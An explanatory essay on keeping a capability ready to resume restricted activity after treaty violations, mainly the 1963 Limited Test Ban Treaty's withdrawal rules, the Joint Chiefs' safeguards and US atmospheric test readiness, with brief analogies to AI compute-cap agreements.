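# Readiness to resume restricted activity as a response to treaty violations

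## What readiness to resume means

The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963, bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows underground tests as long as no radioactive debris spreads beyond the testing state's borders. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, an official history with the full text, the ban also covers peaceful explosions because governments could not easily tell them from weapon tests. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, but Washington still had to decide what it would do if the Soviet Union began testing in the atmosphere again.

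If one party to a treaty cheats or leaves, another can respond by quickly resuming the restricted activity, meaning whatever the agreement forbids or limits. A state can prepare for this by keeping the people, equipment and plans needed to restart the activity, which is called a readiness hedge. The restricted activity was atmospheric nuclear testing in 1963. Under an agreement to limit AI development, it might be training models above a set size.

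### Right, capacity and will

To resume a restricted activity, a state needs the legal right, the material capacity, and the political will. All three appear in the *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* of August 1963, which sets out the terms on which the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, could support the treaty. They wanted to be able to withdraw from it without undue delay. They also treated capacity and will as separate requirements, asking that the country maintain both "the readiness and the determination" to resume atmospheric tests promptly.

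The legal right to resume a restricted activity is separate from the ability to do so, and states often have only one. Iceland ratified the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1964 and may withdraw on the same terms as the United States, but it has no nuclear weapon to test. The same is true of nearly all of the treaty's hundred-odd parties. The three original parties, the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union, had the ability but not the right when the treaty entered into force on 10 October 1963. Each had already tested in the atmosphere, but none could lawfully do so again for at least three months, even if it gave notice of withdrawal that day.

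A state that is free to resume an activity can also lack the will to do so. The nuclear powers had observed an informal moratorium on testing since late 1958. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower announced that the United States no longer considered itself bound by it, and promised only to give warning before any new test. The United States still chose not to test for another twenty months, until after the Soviet Union had resumed.

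The Joint Chiefs seem to have worried more about political will than about equipment. They tied their most serious reservations to the fear that "a euphoria in the West" would wear down vigilance and the willingness to keep paying for defence. This worry is reasonable, because nobody can measure a future president's readiness to order an unpopular test the way an inspector can count ships and instruments.

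### What does not count as a hedge

After 1963 the United States continued testing underground. The treaty allowed this regardless of whether the Soviet Union violated it, so the underground programme was not itself a hedge. The Joint Chiefs listed underground testing and the upkeep of facilities for atmospheric tests as separate items among the four safeguards they requested. Permitted work can shift the military balance even if no one resumes restricted activity. The chiefs expected that the Soviet Union could, in time, cancel any American lead in low-yield weapons by testing underground. They also thought that some effects of nuclear explosions could be learned only from tests in the prohibited environments, so permitted work was an incomplete substitute. Permitted work still supports a hedge, because it keeps the necessary weapon scientists in practice.

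Latent capability is another concept close to readiness. A country that enriches uranium for its power stations owns centrifuges that could also enrich uranium for bombs, but it may have bought them for the fuel. A rough way to tell latent capability from readiness is to ask whether the state would still pay for the facility if it were certain that nobody would ever cheat. It would still pay for a fuel plant that covers its costs, but it would have little reason to pay for an idle test range. Real cases are less clear, since a government may value its fuel plant partly because the plant could also enrich uranium for bombs.

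Secret preparation to cheat can involve the same equipment as a hedge, but a hedging state resumes only after another party has broken or left the agreement, while a cheating state intends to break it first. A hedging state can also prepare openly, at least where the treaty allows it. Article I of the 1963 treaty forbids explosions but not keeping aircraft, instruments or crews ready for one, so the United States could announce its preparations without violating the treaty.

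Other treaties leave less room for readiness. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (2019) explains that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all US and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Neither country could lawfully keep a few in reserve in case the other cheated.

Finally, a state can respond to a violation without resuming the restricted activity. It can impose sanctions, sabotage the violator's facilities or go to the UN Security Council. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes proposals in which the parties jointly hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could stop a violator by withholding its key. These measures all act on the violator, whereas resumption ends the disadvantage of complying with a treaty that another party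 has broken. Resumption is also the only one of these responses that requires a state to be able to carry out the restricted activity itself.

### The right to withdraw

Article IV of the 1963 treaty gives every party the right to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its "supreme interests". It must give all the other parties three months' notice. Each government makes this decision itself and doesn't need a court ruling or a vote of the parties to withdraw.

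The clause also does not require a violation. France and China never signed the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, respectively. An American president could have cited a Chinese test series as an extraordinary event even though China had broken no promise.

The Joint Chiefs found the 90-day notice period satisfactory. They added that they were "impressed, however, by the possibility of an abrupt abrogation by the Soviets", followed by a full series of atmospheric tests. These judgements are hard to reconcile, because if one side waits out the notice period and the other does not, the side that complies can lose up to three months.

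Notice periods for withdrawal vary considerably between treaties. In Finke's survey, the period is three months for the Biological Weapons Convention and for New START, the 2010 US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear arms. It was six months for START, the 1991 predecessor of New START. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires twelve months, and a party at war cannot leave until the conflict ends. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size and guns of warships, required two years.

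Finke also proposes a notice period for AI, in an agreement built around a compute cap, an agreed upper limit on the computing power used to train a model. Finke considers a state outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips to train at the cap and is starting to build a data centre for them. Members should be free of the cap before that state can catch up. The fastest construction of a leading-edge data centre so far took about four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice, which is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of a sample of 86 international agreements. The figure depends on that construction time, and Finke concedes that construction could get faster. The method looks sounder than the figure because it ties the length of notice to how fast a rival can move, whereas a negotiator might otherwise copy three months from an older treaty.

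A government can also change its mind. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that drafted the modern rules, proposed in its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) that a state could revoke a notice at any time before it takes effect. The Commission wanted to encourage states to reconsider. It accepted that other parties use a notice period to prepare for the treaty's end, but assumed that they would allow for a possible reversal.

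North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, took it back before the notice period ended, and announced its withdrawal again in 2003. Finke recounts that many other parties do not recognise that withdrawal, and that the United States, among others, considers North Korea in violation of the treaty. So even if a clause leaves the decision to the withdrawing state, other states do not have to agree that it has left.

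### The right to respond to a breach

The general law of treaties gives parties a separate right, under Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, to suspend or end a treaty after a "material breach". This means either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not allow or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. The International Law Commission chose "material" over "fundamental" because a secondary provision may have persuaded a state to sign. Violating a ban on obstructing inspectors could well be a material breach.

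A breach, however serious, does not end a treaty by itself. It gives the other side a ground it may invoke, and what that side may then do depends on how many parties the treaty has.

If one party to a bilateral treaty commits a material breach, the other may terminate the treaty or suspend it, in whole or in part. In a multilateral treaty, the parties not in breach can do either by unanimous agreement. A party acting alone can only suspend. If the breach has specially affected it, it may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator, but its obligations to the other parties continue.

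That last rule works badly for arms control, as the International Law Commission saw. A state cannot suspend a ban on atmospheric testing towards the Soviet Union alone, because any test would also break its promise to Sweden. The Commission therefore added another rule, expressly with disarmament treaties in mind. Where a treaty is such that one party's material breach radically changes every party's position, any of them may suspend its own obligations towards all the others without asking them first. Otherwise, the Commission reasoned, a state might be unable to protect itself while the violator armed.

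It is arguable whether the 1963 treaty fits this description. A Soviet test series would have transformed the American position but changed little for Sweden, which had no tests to resume. In any case, the Vienna Convention did not yet exist in 1963, and the treaty's withdrawal clause allowed planners to avoid the question.

Article 65 of the Convention also requires a state that wants to suspend or terminate a treaty to notify the other parties and wait at least three months, "except in cases of special urgency". If another state objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. If that fails, according to the International Law Commission, each government must judge the situation for itself and act in good faith. The Commission observed that states denouncing a treaty had often decided to do so for other reasons and alleged a violation mainly as a pretext.

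### Suspending at once or waiting out the notice

The United States used both routes at the end of the INF Treaty. In its *Statement on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* of 1 February 2019, the Trump administration accused Russia of secretly developing and fielding a banned missile. It said the United States would suspend its obligations the next day, and would complete its withdrawal in six months unless Russia destroyed the missiles, their launchers and the associated equipment. The administration based the suspension on customary international law and the withdrawal on the treaty's exit clause. Russia denied any violation and, RFE/RL reported, called on the United States to offer proof.

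Suspension appeals to a state that believes its rival is already ahead, because it lifts the restriction immediately. It also leaves the treaty in existence, so the violator can return to it.

To suspend a treaty for breach, a state must accuse the other side of violating it. This can lead to demands for evidence, which the state may be unwilling to publish if it came from spies or satellites. A state that instead gives notice under the withdrawal clause and waits does not have to prove a breach. Third parties also have less reason to call its resumption a second violation, and it has a few months to bargain, since it can still take the notice back. But it stays bound by the treaty during those months, while the other side may not be complying.

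### Response time, head start and breakout

That price depends partly on how ready the state was to begin with. Response time is the time from the decision to resume to the first resumed activity. If a president orders an atmospheric test on 1 March and the first device explodes on 1 September, the response time is six months.

The 1963 treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. If the president gives notice on 1 March, the country is free to test on 1 June, and it can prepare in the meantime because the treaty does not forbid preparations. If the device is not ready until September, the notice causes no delay. If the country could have tested within three weeks, the same notice would delay it by more than two months. A notice period therefore delays only a state whose response time is shorter than the notice. Better preparation makes that delay matter more and increases the temptation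 to suspend the treaty at once.

Breakout is a fast move, open or secret, from compliance to the forbidden capability. The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing and carried out the first test on 1 September, giving other governments two days' warning. This was a breakout from an informal moratorium, since no treaty banning tests was in force.

A head start is the time during which the violator is active and the other side is not yet. It is normally longer than the response time, because the other side must first notice the violation and decide what to do. In 1961 the United States resumed testing underground two weeks after the first Soviet explosion that year. The Soviet head start was longer in atmospheric testing, which the 1963 treaty would later ban.

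## The Soviet resumption of 1961 and the safeguards of 1963

The case for keeping atmospheric testing ready rested on events two years before the treaty. In September 1961 the Soviet Union ended a long pause in nuclear testing with a large series of atmospheric explosions. The United States did not resume atmospheric testing until April 1962. Many American officials concluded that they had let their test organisation decay during the pause while Moscow used it to prepare, which is partly right. No test ban treaty was in force at the time, although the episode is often described as treaty cheating.

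### A pause without a treaty

On 22 August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop US nuclear tests for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union and Britain stopped too. The three governments would meanwhile negotiate a permanent ban in Geneva. All three rushed to finish their last tests, as Burr and Montford (2003) recount in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a history with declassified documents. The final Soviet test was on 3 November, after the talks had opened.

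The Geneva talks lasted until early 1962 and failed mainly over inspection, so the moratorium rested only on public statements. In August 1959 the Soviet government promised not to test again unless the Western powers did. At the end of that year Eisenhower withdrew his own pledge and declared the United States free to resume testing. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960 and had tested three more by the following spring. When the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, it complained that a member of NATO had been testing all along.

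French testing excuses the Soviet Union only if France counts as one of "the Western powers" in the Soviet promise. Washington thought this a poor excuse, since neither the United States nor Britain had resumed testing. But the Soviet Union broke at most a conditional promise. It had no inspectors to deceive and no obligation to give notice. Americans resented that it had been preparing a test series while negotiating a ban. President Kennedy said that "if they fool us twice, it is our fault".

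### How the United States ran down its test sites

The United States had carried out 35 nuclear tests in the Pacific during the spring and summer of 1958. Joint Task Force 7, a temporary organisation of soldiers and scientists, ran them. Its main base was the proving ground at Eniwetok, an atoll in the Marshall Islands.

By 1960 the government was treating Eniwetok as a site it probably would not need. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that developed and built US nuclear weapons, planned to cut the contractor staff there from about 450 to about 300 by 1 July 1960. The site's yearly running cost would fall from $8.6 million to about $5 million. The AEC expected no significant change in readiness through fiscal year 1961, which ended two months before the Soviet tests began.

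The Defense Department went further, advising on 22 January 1960 that a capability to resume atmospheric or underwater tests at Eniwetok within 12 months was no longer justified. Officials who reviewed the test organisation that year concluded that the task force should also become less ready, because the country seemed less and less likely to resume testing. They also noted that the armed forces wanted more data on the effects of nuclear weapons, and that large explosions in the atmosphere or under water were the best way to get it.

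It is hard to call this negligent, since nobody had ordered new tests and maintaining an idle atoll costs money. But the officials seem to have set readiness by whether they thought the United States would choose to test again, and in the end the Soviet Union forced that decision.

Joint Task Force 7 was disbanded before the moratorium ended. The United States dismantled most of what it needed for testing in both Nevada and the Pacific, according to the physicist John S. Foster Jr. in his foreword to William Ogle's *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985). Ogle, who had been the scientific deputy for the Pacific tests, wrote the history for people who might one day have to resume testing in a hurry. Foster had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory in the early 1960s. Both men knew the subject first-hand, but they also had professional reasons to regret the dismantling.

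### The Soviet series and the American reply

On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded the first device two days later. In an exhibit on its own part in test readiness, Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of US nuclear weapons, counts 45 tests in two months. Foster gives the same number over 65 days and adds that 14 of them exceeded a megaton, the equivalent of a million tons of TNT. He thought the series showed every sign of careful preparation. He was surely right, since no country could improvise that many tests in about two months.

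Sources disagree about the yield of the largest explosion, on 30 October. Foster put it at 63 megatons, Sandia puts it at about 60, and Russian accounts give about 50. The Russian figure is probably better, because American analysts had to estimate the yield from a distance. By any of these figures, it was the largest nuclear explosion in history, with at least three times the yield of the biggest American test, the 15-megaton Bravo shot of 1954.

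Kennedy ordered underground tests in Nevada, which began in mid-September. American atmospheric tests did not begin until late April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet ones. The government had to create a new organisation, Joint Task Force 8, to run the atmospheric series. According to Sandia, its purchasing division worked 60 to 75 hours a week during the operation, and its packers prepared more than 1.3 million pounds of material for shipment within six weeks.

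### How much of the delay was unreadiness

Readiness to test would certainly have let the United States answer the Soviet resumption sooner. It might not have allowed the immediate answer that is usually assumed, because several things besides empty test sites delayed the response.

One reason for the delay was the president's reluctance. Kennedy announced in November 1961 that the country would prepare for atmospheric tests, but he did not announce that it would carry them out until 2 March 1962. The first explosion came less than eight weeks later, which on a strict reading was the American response time. That figure understates the time needed, because the test organisation had been preparing all winter. Still, part of the delay was due to Kennedy, who disliked fallout, faced foreign opposition to testing and was in no hurry to share the blame for it. Foster himself wrote that atmospheric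 tests met especially high political obstacles.

The United States also had difficulty finding a place to test. Eniwetok was in a territory it administered for the United Nations, which made resuming tests there awkward, and it might not have used the site even if it had been better maintained. The government negotiated with Britain for the use of Christmas Island, farther east, and also used Johnston Island, an American possession.

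The abandoned 12-month standard is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the Defense Department had kept it, a force that needed 12 months from September 1961 would have been ready in September 1962. The actual force, starting from very little, was ready more than four months before that. Money and urgency made up for much of the missing preparation. To match the Soviet Union in the autumn of 1961, the United States would have needed a response time of weeks, which nobody had proposed to maintain.

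Lack of readiness caused the most trouble in the complicated tests. Dropping a bomb from an aircraft and measuring the explosion is fairly simple, but studying the effects of a high-altitude explosion requires rockets, instruments and ships to be in the right places at the right second. The Thor missiles chosen to carry the high-altitude devices failed badly enough to interrupt that work for four months, and Sandia had to design and build a substitute rocket in two months in late summer 1962.

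### What the delay cost

The delay added expense and work, and gave the Soviet Union several months of experiments that the United States could not match. By August 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in very large weapons and in knowledge of their effects. They also thought it might have data that the United States lacked on how high-altitude explosions black out radar.

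The delay explains only part of this. The Soviet Union would have learned just as much from its 45 tests even if American aircraft had been dropping test bombs the same week. A quick response lets a state gain knowledge of its own, but it doesn't take away what its rival has learned. The American lag in very large weapons was also partly a choice, since the chiefs had not considered it important to acquire them.

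The eight-month delay did not shift the overall balance of forces, and it mattered less than the alarm of 1961 had suggested. In August 1963, after all the Soviet gains up to then, the chiefs still judged that the United States was clearly ahead in its ability to wage strategic nuclear war and probably ahead in tactical nuclear war. They considered bombs, aircraft and missiles as well as the quality of designs. A series of tests improves designs, but a country needs years to turn better designs into deployed weapons.

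The experience therefore supports a narrower lesson than the usual one, namely that a closed state can secretly prepare a large test series and begin it almost without warning, while an open state that has sent its specialists home will need months to respond. It provides little evidence about whether a closed state would cheat on a signed treaty, or whether American readiness would have stopped the Soviet Union from testing.

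### The Joint Chiefs change their position

The same distinction between secret cheating and sudden resumption runs through what the Joint Chiefs wrote in the summer of 1963.

On 16 July 1963, as negotiations on a limited test ban opened in Moscow, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Defense Secretary Robert McNamara that such a ban would be "militarily disadvantageous". Their *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara* (1963), then top secret, lists tests they thought the Soviet Union could carry out with reasonable confidence that the United States would miss them or fail to prove them. The list includes occasional explosions of up to 20 kilotons at high altitude over remote parts of the southern hemisphere, kiloton-sized tests under water, and a rare, very large test in outer space. The chiefs concluded that only overriding non-military reasons could make such a treaty serve the national interest.

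Four weeks later they supported it. In their statement of 12 August, the Joint Chiefs of Staff measured the finished treaty against four criteria:

- The Soviet Union must not have, or be able to gain, a significant lead in an important area of weapon technology that the United States could not overcome under the treaty. The chiefs found that the treaty fell short here, because the United States could not catch up in very large weapons.
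- Successful cheating must not seriously damage the military balance. The chiefs now judged that secret Soviet gains would be "a relatively minor factor", provided that the United States kept adequate safeguards. Tests in space would be difficult and expensive to hide, and tests in the air or under water would run a fairly high risk of detection, depending on their size.
- Withdrawal must be uncomplicated. The 90-day clause satisfied them.
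- If the treaty failed either of the two tests about Soviet advantage and cheating, it must bring compensating benefits elsewhere. The chiefs found these in politics. The treaty might deepen the split between the Soviet Union and China, slow the spread of nuclear weapons and reduce tension.

The statement cites no new intelligence about Soviet abilities that would explain why cheating looked so much less dangerous in August than in July. The chiefs said they had deliberately set aside their earlier positions. They could point to the safeguards, and by then the president had publicly endorsed the treaty, so opposing it would have meant an open break with him.

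The Joint Chiefs of Staff had also softened a condition. In July they had insisted that the United States must be willing to withdraw on reasonable evidence of a violation. They doubted that it would be, because American experts would have to agree that a violation had occurred, the government would need evidence it could show the world, and friendly countries would press it to overlook the violation. In August the chiefs asked only that the treaty allow the United States to withdraw on reasonable evidence.

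Their worry about an abrupt Soviet abrogation, which would have repeated the events of 1961, remained. Kennedy had also spoken of secret preparations for a sudden withdrawal in a television address on 26 July. An isolated hidden test must be small or remote to escape notice, which limits what the cheater can learn from it. But a state that has decided to leave the treaty can test as often and as large as it likes, and its advantage lasts until the other side is testing too.

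### The four safeguards

The chiefs proposed four safeguards, and Deputy Secretary Roswell Gilpatric explained how the Defense Department would carry them out in a letter of 23 August to the Senate Armed Services Committee. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy reprinted the letter in *AEC Supplemental Authorizing Legislation, Fiscal Year 1964* (1963), its record of a hearing held that October.

Safeguard A called for "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing underground nuclear test programs" to improve American weapons in every area of military importance. Gilpatric promised to revise the underground programme to serve as many of the aims of unrestricted testing as possible, and to keep the government's own rules on what to test no stricter than the spirit of the treaty.

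Safeguard B committed the government to maintaining modern nuclear laboratories, with research programmes interesting enough to attract and keep good scientists. The chiefs had seen during the moratorium how an organisation dwindles when it has nothing to do. Gilpatric listed three AEC laboratories and seven Defense Department laboratories, and described their basic research, training schemes and sabbaticals.

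Under Safeguard C, the United States would keep "the facilities and resources necessary to institute promptly nuclear tests in the atmosphere". These could be called on if the Soviet Union abrogated the treaty or any of its terms, or if tests were judged to have become essential to national security. The second condition was broader than a hedge against violation, since it would have covered a Chinese bomb or an American design that needed an atmospheric test, even if the Soviet Union complied throughout.

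The chiefs defined "promptly" to mean that the United States should be able to test weapons already in its stockpile about two months after a decision, new designs in about three months, and the effects of explosions in about six. McNamara thought the country could reach the six-month standard in about a year. The longest target was for effects tests, which had also given the most trouble in 1962. The targets were realistic about speed, since even a two-month wait would have given the Soviet Union a head start of most of the autumn of 1961.

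Under Safeguard D, the United States would improve its ability to monitor the treaty, detect violations and follow Soviet and Chinese nuclear work, "within feasible and practical limits". Gilpatric admitted that the government could not guarantee that it would identify every violation. But he pointed out that the Soviet Union could not be sure of escaping detection, because it would never know exactly how small a test had to be to go unnoticed.

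Part of Safeguard C's value depends on this monitoring. If the United States took four months to establish that the Soviet Union was testing in secret and two more to resume its own tests, the Soviet Union would have a six-month head start. Monitoring matters much less against the open resumption that the chiefs feared most, because a state conducting dozens of large explosions makes no effort to conceal them.

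### The bargain with the Senate

A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, and the administration believed it could not get them if the chiefs opposed the treaty. Burr and Montford judge that hostile testimony from the chiefs would have doomed it, and that the chiefs approved it on condition that the White House met their terms on testing and monitoring. Senators then took up the chiefs' safeguards. On 14 August the Armed Services Committee's Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee, which was suspicious of the treaty, formally asked the administration how it would carry them out.

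Gilpatric answered in a letter, and General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, sent a companion letter the same day with the standards by which senators could judge the programme. Taylor added that the chiefs considered the promised actions sufficient for the time being. His standards match Gilpatric's promises almost word for word, so the Pentagon's civilians and officers had plainly agreed on a position beforehand.

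The Senate's Democratic and Republican leaders, Mike Mansfield and Everett Dirksen, still suggested to Kennedy that a further statement would help. He wrote to them on 10 September with "unqualified and unequivocal assurances", which the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy also reprinted. He promised vigorous underground testing, strong laboratories, better detection and readiness to resume testing in the prohibited environments.

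Kennedy added that the United States kept the right to resume atmospheric testing "forthwith" if the Soviet Union tested in violation of the treaty. The withdrawal clause did not allow immediate resumption, so he was relying on the separate right to respond to a breach. He did not explain how quickly the government would decide that a breach had happened, the step that had worried the chiefs in July.

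Half of the letter dealt with matters other than the safeguards, apparently to answer points that undecided senators might raise. Kennedy assured the senators that the treaty did not limit the use of nuclear weapons in war, a point former President Eisenhower had asked him to make clear. He promised action if anyone used Cuba to get round the treaty. He denied that letting East Germany sign meant recognising it as a state, and he said that the government would continue to develop nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes.

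On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than it needed. Among those voting, 83 per cent of Democrats and 76 per cent of Republicans were in favour. Those against included Richard Russell, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee, to whom Gilpatric and Taylor had addressed their letters.

### Insurance or the price of consent

One can read the safeguards as a military precaution that responsible officers demanded because they remembered 1961. Or one can read them as a political bargain, in which Kennedy gave hawks in the Pentagon and the Senate the larger weapons programme they wanted in return for their consent to the treaty.

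Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium* (2018), offer a theory of such payments. They ask why a president who is known to favour disarmament finds it hard to get an arms control treaty approved, and what he can do about it. In their model each politician *i* weighs the cost of military spending against what it buys abroad:

U_i = (1 − m_D) + g_i · m_D / (m_D + m_F)

Here m_D is the share of its resources that the country spends on its armed forces, and m_F is the share its rival spends. The first term is what remains for other purposes. The fraction at the end is the country's share of some international prize, such as territory or influence, and g_i is the weight the politician puts on that prize, which is high for a hawk. If the rival spends 0.2 of its resources, a politician with a weight of 1 would like to spend about 0.25, and a politician with a weight of 2 about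 0.43.

A strongly dovish president would like to cut spending whether or not the rival keeps the treaty, so the Senate can learn little from his signature about whether the treaty is safe. A senator with access to secret information could reassure the others, but such specialists tend to be more hawkish than their colleagues and may dislike even a safe treaty. The president can win over a specialist by offering something the specialist values, usually more military effort in an area the treaty leaves open. The extra cost of this concession is the ratification premium.

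In the model, an endorsement that the president wins through concessions is still informative, because a hawkish specialist would demand much larger concessions to endorse a treaty that the rival was going to break. If the concessions are moderate, the other senators can infer that the treaty is reasonably safe. This only works if they can see the terms of the deal, and if the specialist really would refuse to accept cuts in return for small concessions when the rival is cheating.

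Kreps and colleagues test the idea on two pairs of treaties. Richard Nixon got the first strategic arms agreements of 1972 through the Senate with concessions that he mostly wanted to make anyway. To win support for the treaty that followed them, Jimmy Carter had to offer a defence budget increase of about 4 per cent, and he withdrew it from consideration after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. George W. Bush won approval of his 2002 treaty with Russia without significant concessions. Barack Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years to modernise the nuclear arsenal before the Senate approved New START. The Democratic presidents had to concede much more than the Republicans in these four cases, though four cases cannot establish a general rule.

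The treaty of 1963 is not among the four, and the theory fits it only partly. Kennedy was a Democrat asking for restraint towards the Soviet Union, he offered more effort in areas that the treaty did not cover, and Kreps and colleagues name Senator Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democrat, as a crucial endorser. But Kennedy had run for president in 1960 on the charge that his predecessor had let the country fall behind in missiles, so he was not clearly a dove. The theory also excludes concessions to the Joint Chiefs and covers only the additional concessions needed to win over senators. In 1963 the chiefs wrote the terms and the senators adopted them, so the same concessions satisfied both.

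The budget supports the view that the safeguards were a concession made in return for support of the treaty. On 24 October, a month after the vote, the AEC told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that it would raise the operating budget for weapons by $94.6 million, or about 14 per cent, to pay for more underground tests and for readiness to test in the atmosphere. It also asked for 12 construction projects, costing $17.9 million, in partial fulfilment of the safeguards. These included a radiochemistry building at Livermore and a $255,000 extension to the cafeteria there, whose connection with nuclear weapons is less obvious. The extension could be defended on the grounds that Safeguard B was about keeping scientists. But it looks very much as though the laboratories already had a list of things they wanted, and the treaty gave them an occasion to ask.

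Some in Congress thought the payment too small. Craig Hosmer, a Republican congressman from California, estimated at the same hearing that the safeguards would need about $1 billion in capital spending and another $250 million a year. He also complained that he knew of no one in overall charge of them. If the safeguards had been only a payment, Hosmer should not have cared much who ran them once the laboratories had their money.

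The memorandum of 16 July is better evidence for the insurance reading. In this secret paper to their own superior, the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed readiness to test in the atmosphere among their conditions, because the United States had to be able to react quickly if the Soviet Union resumed testing. Officers can exaggerate a need in secret papers too, but the Chiefs did not invent this one for the ratification debate, since they wrote before there was a treaty text for senators to bargain over.

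The two readings also overlap more than they appear to. As Kreps and colleagues point out, a senator can hardly vouch for a treaty's safety in exchange for a new dam, because the exchange would discredit the endorsement. The concession has to look like prudent defence policy, which is easiest if it has some military use.

The four safeguards probably differ in how much their value depends on the risk of cheating. A state would pay for good weapon laboratories and underground tests even if it were certain that nobody would ever cheat, because they improve its weapons. Those safeguards gave the hawks something they already wanted. Safeguard C, an idle capacity for atmospheric tests, is worth much less to anyone who expects the treaty to hold. By that measure it was the purest insurance of the four. It also had the fewest natural supporters once the vote was over, and the government let it lapse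 in the 1970s.

### More tests underground

Critics of the bargain object that it moved the arms race underground. Burr and Montford credit the treaty with improving public health by ending atmospheric testing by the two superpowers, but say it also helped them develop new weapons by making underground tests routine. China and France called the treaty hypocritical. The United States went on to conduct more than 700 underground tests before it stopped in 1992, over twice as many as it had conducted in all environments before the treaty.

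The safeguards don't account for most of the underground testing that followed the treaty. The treaty permitted underground tests, the United States had been conducting them again since September 1961, and the armed forces wanted them with or without a promise to the Senate. But the safeguards did add to the programme. Gilpatric told the senators that it would grow beyond what the government had planned for fiscal year 1964, and the AEC found the money within weeks of the vote. A president who later wanted to slow the programme would have had to explain why he was abandoning a condition of the treaty's approval.

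The same complaint came up in 1979. When Carter was considering a larger defence budget to win votes for his treaty, three senators, George McGovern, Mark Hatfield and William Proxmire, urged him not to violate its spirit by building up the arms it left out. Kreps and colleagues similarly conclude that the cuts in such treaties generally overstate the real reduction in military effort, because the president has offset part of them with increases elsewhere.

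Gilpatric argued, on the other side, that a large underground programme helps protect the treaty, because a state that can lawfully test underground has less reason to test secretly in the atmosphere. This is plausible for designs that engineers can check underground, but not for studying effects that occur only in the air or in space. It also implies that the arrangement was most stable while both sides kept testing. Kennedy told Mansfield and Dirksen that underground tests would continue until other nations' policies made a more comprehensive treaty possible. When the United States signed a comprehensive ban in 1996, the Clinton administration offered the Senate new safeguards to accompany it.

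## How the United States kept atmospheric testing ready, and how readiness declined

By 1965 the United States could have exploded a nuclear device over the Pacific about two months after a president ordered it, which matched the fastest standard the Joint Chiefs had set for Safeguard C. It kept to that standard for about four years, then accepted slower responses to save money. In 1993 Congress stopped funding the capability. The Soviet Union never resumed atmospheric testing, so nobody learned how well the American preparations would have worked.

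### Sites, aircraft and crews

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) shared the job of keeping atmospheric testing ready with the Defense Atomic Support Agency (DASA), the Pentagon's nuclear weapons agency. The AEC's *Nevada Operations Office Planning Directive for Off-Continent Activities* (1970), a classified guide for the officials and contractors involved, sets out how they divided the work. The Pentagon supplied aircraft, ships, missiles, long-distance communications and weather data. The AEC assembled and fired the devices, measured their yield and was responsible for public safety away from the test site.

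Johnston Atoll, about 700 nautical miles from Honolulu, had an airfield and rocket launch pads. In Hawaii, crews would assemble the devices and load the bombers at Barbers Point Naval Air Station. Aircraft carrying instruments would fly from Hickam Air Force Base, and small rockets would go up from a range on Kauai.

Most of this equipment was for measurement, because a test provides little information unless it is measured. In 1963 the Air Force and the weapon laboratories converted three large jets, renamed NC-135s, into flying laboratories that could record an explosion from a chosen position in the air. Smaller aircraft would fly through the cloud and collect debris so that chemists could work out how efficiently the device had burned. Rockets stockpiled on Kauai were also meant to collect samples. Sandia built bomb-shaped test vehicles that had arming and fuzing systems and could hold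 devices of various sizes.

Joint Task Force 8, which the government had created in a hurry for the 1962 tests, became a small standing organisation. *Defense's Nuclear Agency, 1947–1997* (2002), the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's official history of DASA and its successors, lists 159 posts in the task force in June 1965 (57 officers and 102 enlisted personnel), out of 6,847 in the whole agency. The task force could plan a test series, but it would have had to borrow almost everyone needed to carry it out.

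### Practising without a bomb

Every year from 1964 to 1968, the task force borrowed those people for a full-scale exercise in the Pacific. Operation Paddlewheel in 1967 had 971 members, including 170 from Sandia. Technicians assembled a test vehicle at Barbers Point, and the Air Force dropped it from a B-52 near Kingman Reef, south of Hawaii. The vehicle held equipment that imitated the magnetic and radiation signals of a nuclear explosion, so the NC-135 crews had something to record. Smaller vehicles dropped alongside it sent further data to the aircraft.

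The exercises tested nearly everything except the nuclear device and the president's decision. They were still much smaller than a real test series. In the 1958 Pacific tests, the scientific unit alone had 2,665 members.

An annual exercise leaves a crew idle for much of the year, and good scientists soon leave a job that is mostly waiting. The laboratories therefore asked the AEC for permission to use the aircraft for research. In May 1965, 27 Sandia staff flew to the South Pacific to study a solar eclipse. In November 1966, an NC-135 flew along the path of the moon's shadow off Brazil at 600 miles per hour, which gave its scientists three minutes and one second of total eclipse, compared with less than two minutes for observers on the ground. Crews studied cosmic rays on other expeditions, and in 1967 two aircraft, one based in New Zealand and one in Alaska, observed the southern and northern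 lights at the same time.

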